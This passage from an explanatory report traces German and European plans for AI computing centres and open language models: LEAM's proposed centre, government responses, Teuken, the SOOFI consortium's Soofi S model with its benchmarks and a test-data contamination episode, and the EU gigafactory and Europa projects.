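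The study team considered financing the centre with public money, private money, or a partnership of the two. Many of the large companies they interviewed were open to a joint venture or a public-private partnership, though their answers were not commitments. Public funding would fit the aim of giving the models away, because a private investor would need to earn money from them, perhaps by charging for computing time and technical help. A partnership would share the risk, but the partners would have to agree on whose models to train first. The team recommended setting up a company to develop the project further, and according to eco's *Start signal for LEAM in the Rhenish mining area*, a LEAM GmbH later planned a centre in Hürth, near Cologne.

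### How big was the centre LEAM wanted?

One training run gives a good sense of the scale. Engineers measure the work in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. In the KI Bundesverband's *KI-Infrastruktur für das Training großer Modelle in Deutschland* (2025), Bienert, Kersting, four DFKI researchers and others put the training of Llama 3 70B at 7.7 million GPU-hours. Llama 3 is a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, and this version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. On 5,000 GPUs the run takes

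7,700,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1,540 hours, or about 64 days.

That is a lower limit because it excludes interruptions and time spent waiting for data. Preparing the training data takes roughly another 2 million GPU-hours, or 17 days on the same machine. On LEAM's 4,480 GPUs, the training run alone would take about 72 days, assuming equally fast chips.

The centre LEAM asked for was roughly the right size to train one good open model at a time, with little capacity to spare. The study team had budgeted about 3.1 million GPU-hours for each run, and Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, needed two and a half times that. By Hess and Sieker's figures, the centre could also have trained GPT-4 in about 89 days. But its chips would not have been available to test new ideas during that time, and the study team considered constant experimentation essential for anyone who wanted to lead.

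European researchers have since received computing time on this scale, but not their own machine. In May 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) announced a grant of 8.8 million GPU-hours for EuroLingua-GPT, a one-year project to train multilingual models on European supercomputers. The grant equals about 1,000 chips running all year, and training a model like Llama 3 70B once would have used almost 90% of it.

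The table compares LEAM with the machines available when its planners were writing and with newer or planned ones. It treats all chips as equally fast, which overstates the older machines' relative performance.

| Computing centre | GPUs | Time for a run of 7.7 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart, maximum available at once in 2022 | 192 | 4.6 years |
| Jülich, share used by OpenGPT-X in 2022 | 320 | 2.7 years |
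| LEAM, as planned in January 2023 | 4,480 | 72 days |
| Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud in Munich | up to 10,000 | 32 days |
| Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich | about 20,000 | 16 days |
| EU gigafactory, planned minimum | 100,000 | 3 days |

By 2026 the centre that LEAM wanted would have been mid-sized even in Germany. The planned gigafactories are more than twenty times larger, and *The Blue Swan AI Gigafactory* (Kranzlmüller, 2026) presents a proposal to build one in Bavaria. The KI Bundesverband's requirements have also grown. Its 2025 paper still gives 5,000 GPUs as the minimum for a specialised centre, but says competitive models need more than 10,000 working in parallel.

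The same paper contains an argument against building too many such centres. A company can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to 100,000 examples of its own in a few hours on a single H100, and smaller data centres can run the finished model. Only the original training needs thousands of chips in one place. That supports LEAM's idea of training a model once and sharing it, but German companies can adapt an open-weight model from abroad with just as little computing power.

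The service organisation may be harder to replace than the chips. SOOFI, where DFKI lists Slusallek as a team member, comes closest to it. According to Deutsche Telekom (2025), scientists from six research institutions and two start-ups plan to train a model with about 100 billion parameters in Telekom's Munich cloud. They rent their computers under a contract worth tens of millions of euros, whereas LEAM's staff would have had their own centre.

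## How far the calls were taken up

### The government's reply to LEAM

The German government gave its first detailed response to the LEAM study in March 2023, two months after the study came out. Members of the Bundestag from the AfD, a far-right opposition party, had submitted 19 questions about the initiative in paper 20/5844. The economics ministry answered them in paper 20/6231, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*.

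The KI Bundesverband had warned that a lack of compute acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty in AI. The government disagreed and pointed to its existing research programmes. It accepted that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market for foundation models and that German companies therefore used American ones, but it had no information on how many did so or why. It named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as a European alternative. The example soon became outdated because Aleph Alpha turned to customised applications. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026), the company presented Kolibri, a new specialised model for public administration and industry, in October 2026, shortly after announcing a transatlantic venture for sovereign AI with the Canadian firm Cohere.

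The government called the association's early estimate of 300 million euros for a computing centre plausible. It gave a single-paragraph answer to nine of the 19 questions, including those about how, when and with what funds it would support LEAM. It said it was reviewing the options technically and legally, and considering using computing centres that already existed or were under construction. It did not promise a sum or a date. The only new compute it cited was a programme of four AI service centres for universities and companies, with 55 million euros in funding until 2025.

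How the review ended is unclear, but there is no sign of a federal grant for the centre. By July 2025 LEAM GmbH had a smaller plan, a Centre for Sovereign AI (CESAI) in Hürth, in a lignite mining region that is looking for new industries. eco put the planned public funding at about 130 million euros, roughly a third of the feasibility study's estimate, with private capital on top. LEAM could by then apply for the money but did not yet have it. There is no evidence that a grant followed or that a LEAM computer is running in Hürth. CESAI does exist as an organisation, with Bienert as managing director, but the German models that followed were trained on computers belonging to others.

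### From Teuken to SOOFI

OpenGPT-X, the first of the publicly funded model projects, began in January 2022, a year before the LEAM study, so it can't be a result of the study. DFKI gives the project's total budget as 19 million euros, of which 14.9 million was public funding. The KI Bundesverband was a partner in OpenGPT-X while it was promoting LEAM, so the same circle of people was behind both, but no known document shows that the 2021 LEAM campaign helped win the grant. Slusallek doesn't appear in the project, which the language technologist Georg Rehm led for DFKI.

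In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that anyone can download and use commercially. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual und Open Source* (2024) explains that the team trained it on all 24 official EU languages, with about half of the text in languages other than English. The team also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Common tokenizers split long German, Finnish or Hungarian words into many pieces, and each extra piece takes computing time. The research was useful, and the model literally met LEAM's demand for an open European model, but GPT-3, which had prompted LEAM, was 25 times larger and more than four years older.

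SOOFI, which started in November 2025, has a much better claim to be LEAM's successor. The KI Bundesverband coordinates it, Bienert represents the association in it, and the ministry that commissioned the LEAM study funds it, with 20 million euros until the end of July 2026. The goal was an open model with 100 billion parameters and a version that reasons through problems in steps. KI Bundesverband's *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* also repeats LEAM's argument and warns that German companies could become mere users of foreign technology, as they did with cloud services. The links between the people and organisations behind the two projects are well documented, but the ministry has not been quoted as crediting the LEAM study for its decision to fund SOOFI.

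Slusallek's part in SOOFI is harder to establish. The launch statement names only Antonio Krüger for DFKI. The institute's 2026 announcement lists Slusallek second among four DFKI people and tags his department along with several others. The technical report on the first model credits roughly 30 people, including his DFKI colleagues Kersting and Simon Ostermann, but not Slusallek. He may be working on applications, which would suit his research on simulation, or he may only be lending his name and department.

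### Soofi S and its design

The consortium announced its first model, Soofi S, in mid-June 2026, as Washington was cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion at a time. In 23 of its 52 layers, the parameters are divided among 128 "experts", and a small router picks six of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Another 23 layers condense the preceding text into a fixed-size summary, whereas an ordinary model must constantly reread a record that grows with the text.

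This makes the model fast. With 32 requests of 40,000 tokens each, a single chip produced about 4,800 tokens per second, nine times as many as with a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral. That is a substantial saving for a company that wants to run a model on its own hardware.

However, the team used the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained the model with Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips. At least three quarters of the text pool for the first and longest training phase also came from data sets that Nvidia had released. Droste and colleagues give good reasons for reusing the architecture. Existing software could run the model from the first day, and a comparison with Nemotron would show what their German data had added. This approach was probably the best use of 20 million euros. But "sovereign" here refers to where the consortium trained the model and who can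 run it, more than to where the technology came from.

Soofi S also fits poorly with CLAIRE's argument that AI carries a society's values, because it learned mostly from English text. German made up about 9% of the training tokens, and some of that was machine-translated from English. The other 22 official EU languages were almost absent from the data, although LEAM had wanted to cover many of them. Soofi S may still suit German offices better than an American model does.

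### How good is it?

Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other open models. The table gives their averages, in percent, for the main rivals. "Open source" here means the developers also published their training data or a detailed account of it.

| Model | Developer | Group | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | open weight | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, United States | open weight | 79.0 | 85.1 |
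| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral, France | open weight | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| **Soofi S** | SOOFI, Germany | open source | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, United States | open weight | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI, United States | open source | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland | open source | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | EU-funded consortium | open source | 68.9 | 76.7 |
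| Alia 40B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | open source | 66.7 | 74.9 |

Soofi S is clearly the best of the open-source group. Other claims about it depend on which models it is compared with. DFKI announced that the model leads its peer group in German, but Qwen3.5, which is about the same size and has about as many active parameters, scores higher in both German and English. The claim that Soofi S beats every European "sovereign" model holds only because Mistral's model is not counted as one. Soofi S roughly ties with Ministral, scoring a point higher in German and half a point lower in English. The comparison includes no frontier models.

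The comparison with Nemotron is more interesting because the two models share a design. The German data raised the German average by 4.6 points without lowering the English average. This is decent evidence that a small team can adapt an existing recipe to its own language at modest cost. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the team added reworded exercises from 25 standard tests to the training data. On LBPP, a programming test designed to avoid questions already in models' training data, Soofi S scored 31.0 and Nemotron 38.1, although Soofi S scored higher on the two older English programming tests.

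In July outsiders found a more serious problem in the published data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a hard science test the consortium had used to evaluate the model. The test's makers had stored all their questions under the label "train", so the consortium's software treated them as training data. The team dropped GPQA, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and reported that the ranking had not changed. Ellamind, a German start-up, then confirmed the results with questions it had kept secret, but it belongs to the consortium, so this was not an outside test.

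The episode is embarrassing for the team, but it supports their argument about transparency. Nobody noticed the mistake during training because the GPQA score rose gradually, and outsiders caught it only because they could read the data. Publishing the data can't guarantee what a model has learned, which was Slusallek's worry in 2021, but it lets outsiders check what the model was trained on.

Critics also called Soofi S "overtrained" because it was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, while a well-known rule from 2022 recommends about 20. This criticism is weak because the rule is meant for getting the most from a fixed training budget, and a company that runs a model every day will gladly accept extra training in return for a smaller model. A flaw in handling long texts matters more, since the consortium is advertising the model for analyzing long technical documents. When asked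 to pick out the most frequent words in texts of more than 32,000 tokens, Soofi S succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with at least 60% for Nemotron. The two were about equal on the other 12 tasks in that test.

In August, the model card that Soofi posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still described a closed beta for selected partners and stated that it was "not an open release", although The Decoder's headline speaks of a release. According to the card, the base model had undergone no safety tuning, and the field for verified quality standards contained only the word "TODO". Soofi had so far delivered documentation, but not the certification that DFKI wanted for trustworthy AI. At the end of July, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) reported that a chatbot was due within weeks. On 7 September, the consortium was still preparing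 the general release, according to Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026). There is no sign of a later announcement.

### How large is it?

Engineers estimate the work of training by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For Soofi S this gives

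6 × 3 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Soofi S needed about a twentieth of that. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations. That upper limit is about 200 times what Soofi S needed, though some Claude models may have needed far less. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If he is right, Europe's shortage of experienced researchers may hurt it as much as its shortage of chips, as Hess and Sieker suspected.

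The training run took about 253,000 GPU-hours between 24 March and 13 May 2026. LEAM's planned 4,480 chips could have done it in under two and a half days if they had been as fast. The run used about 210 chips on average and 512 at most, though Deutsche Telekom had promised SOOFI exclusive use of more than 1,000 from March. Ermisch writes that up to 1,024 worked on the model at once, which may refer to everything the project had reserved. The other chips presumably ran experiments and trained the chat versions. Even so, the gap is a small example of Hess and Sieker's worry about idle machines.

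The original goal of 100 billion parameters looks too ambitious in hindsight. If all of them were active and the data stayed the same, training would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed of the Soofi S run, that would take more than eight million GPU-hours, or eleven months on all the reserved chips, and the grant ran out five months after the chips became available. A larger model would have to activate only some of its parameters, as Soofi S does, or train on less data. The Decoder reported in July that a bigger version, Soofi L, was already in training, while Ermisch wrote in September that the consortium would turn to larger models if the project continued. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the team may have started a run without the money to finish it.

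### Chips and joint institutions

OpenGPT-X and SOOFI together received about 35 million euros of public money in four and a half years, roughly a tenth of what LEAM's centre would have cost. The sums announced for European computing centres are much larger. The news agency Xinhua reports in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) that von der Leyen told EU leaders on 13 November of plans for seven AI gigafactories costing about 30 billion euros. This figure is planned investment, not money spent or chips in operation.

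The gigafactories resemble the "Google-scale" facility that CLAIRE demanded in 2018. But by the time the EU planned them, many companies and governments wanted more European compute, and no known document links the decision to CLAIRE, LEAM or Slusallek. The seven sites won't provide the single hub that CLAIRE had in mind, but at more than four billion euros each, they are far larger than the modest grants it complained about in 2023.

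In June 2026, the European Commission announced that Europa, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, had won its Frontier AI Grand Challenge (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Europa is to develop an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The competition required the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, and EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year.

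A 2.5% share of the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich would be only about 500 chips, roughly as many as Soofi S used at its peak. Other EuroHPC machines will add to this, but probably not enough to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on as much text as Soofi S. A sparse model is more realistic, and the competition rules encourage one. If a tenth of the parameters were active, as in Soofi S, training on the same amount of text would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which 500 chips like those in Munich could complete in about nine months. That is 13 times the compute used for Soofi S, but still below the AI Act's threshold. Europa could well become the best open model from Europe, but calling it a "frontier" model would be generous.

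Europa comes closest of the current projects to the public model that Hoos wanted in 2024, but it has no dedicated site and is led by a company instead of scientists. There is no documented link between Europa and Hoos, Slusallek or LEAM. The European Commission presents the competition as part of its own Apply AI Strategy.

Nobody has built the "CERN for AI". Slusallek's institute DFKI and the French research institute Inria want to set up a more modest binational AI centre in Saarbrücken, although nothing connects Slusallek to it personally. It would join two national institutes instead of laboratories from across the continent. Universität des Saarlandes (2026) reported in July that the centre, then still an intention, is meant to make Europe less dependent on the big technology companies and to benefit the Saarland as well.
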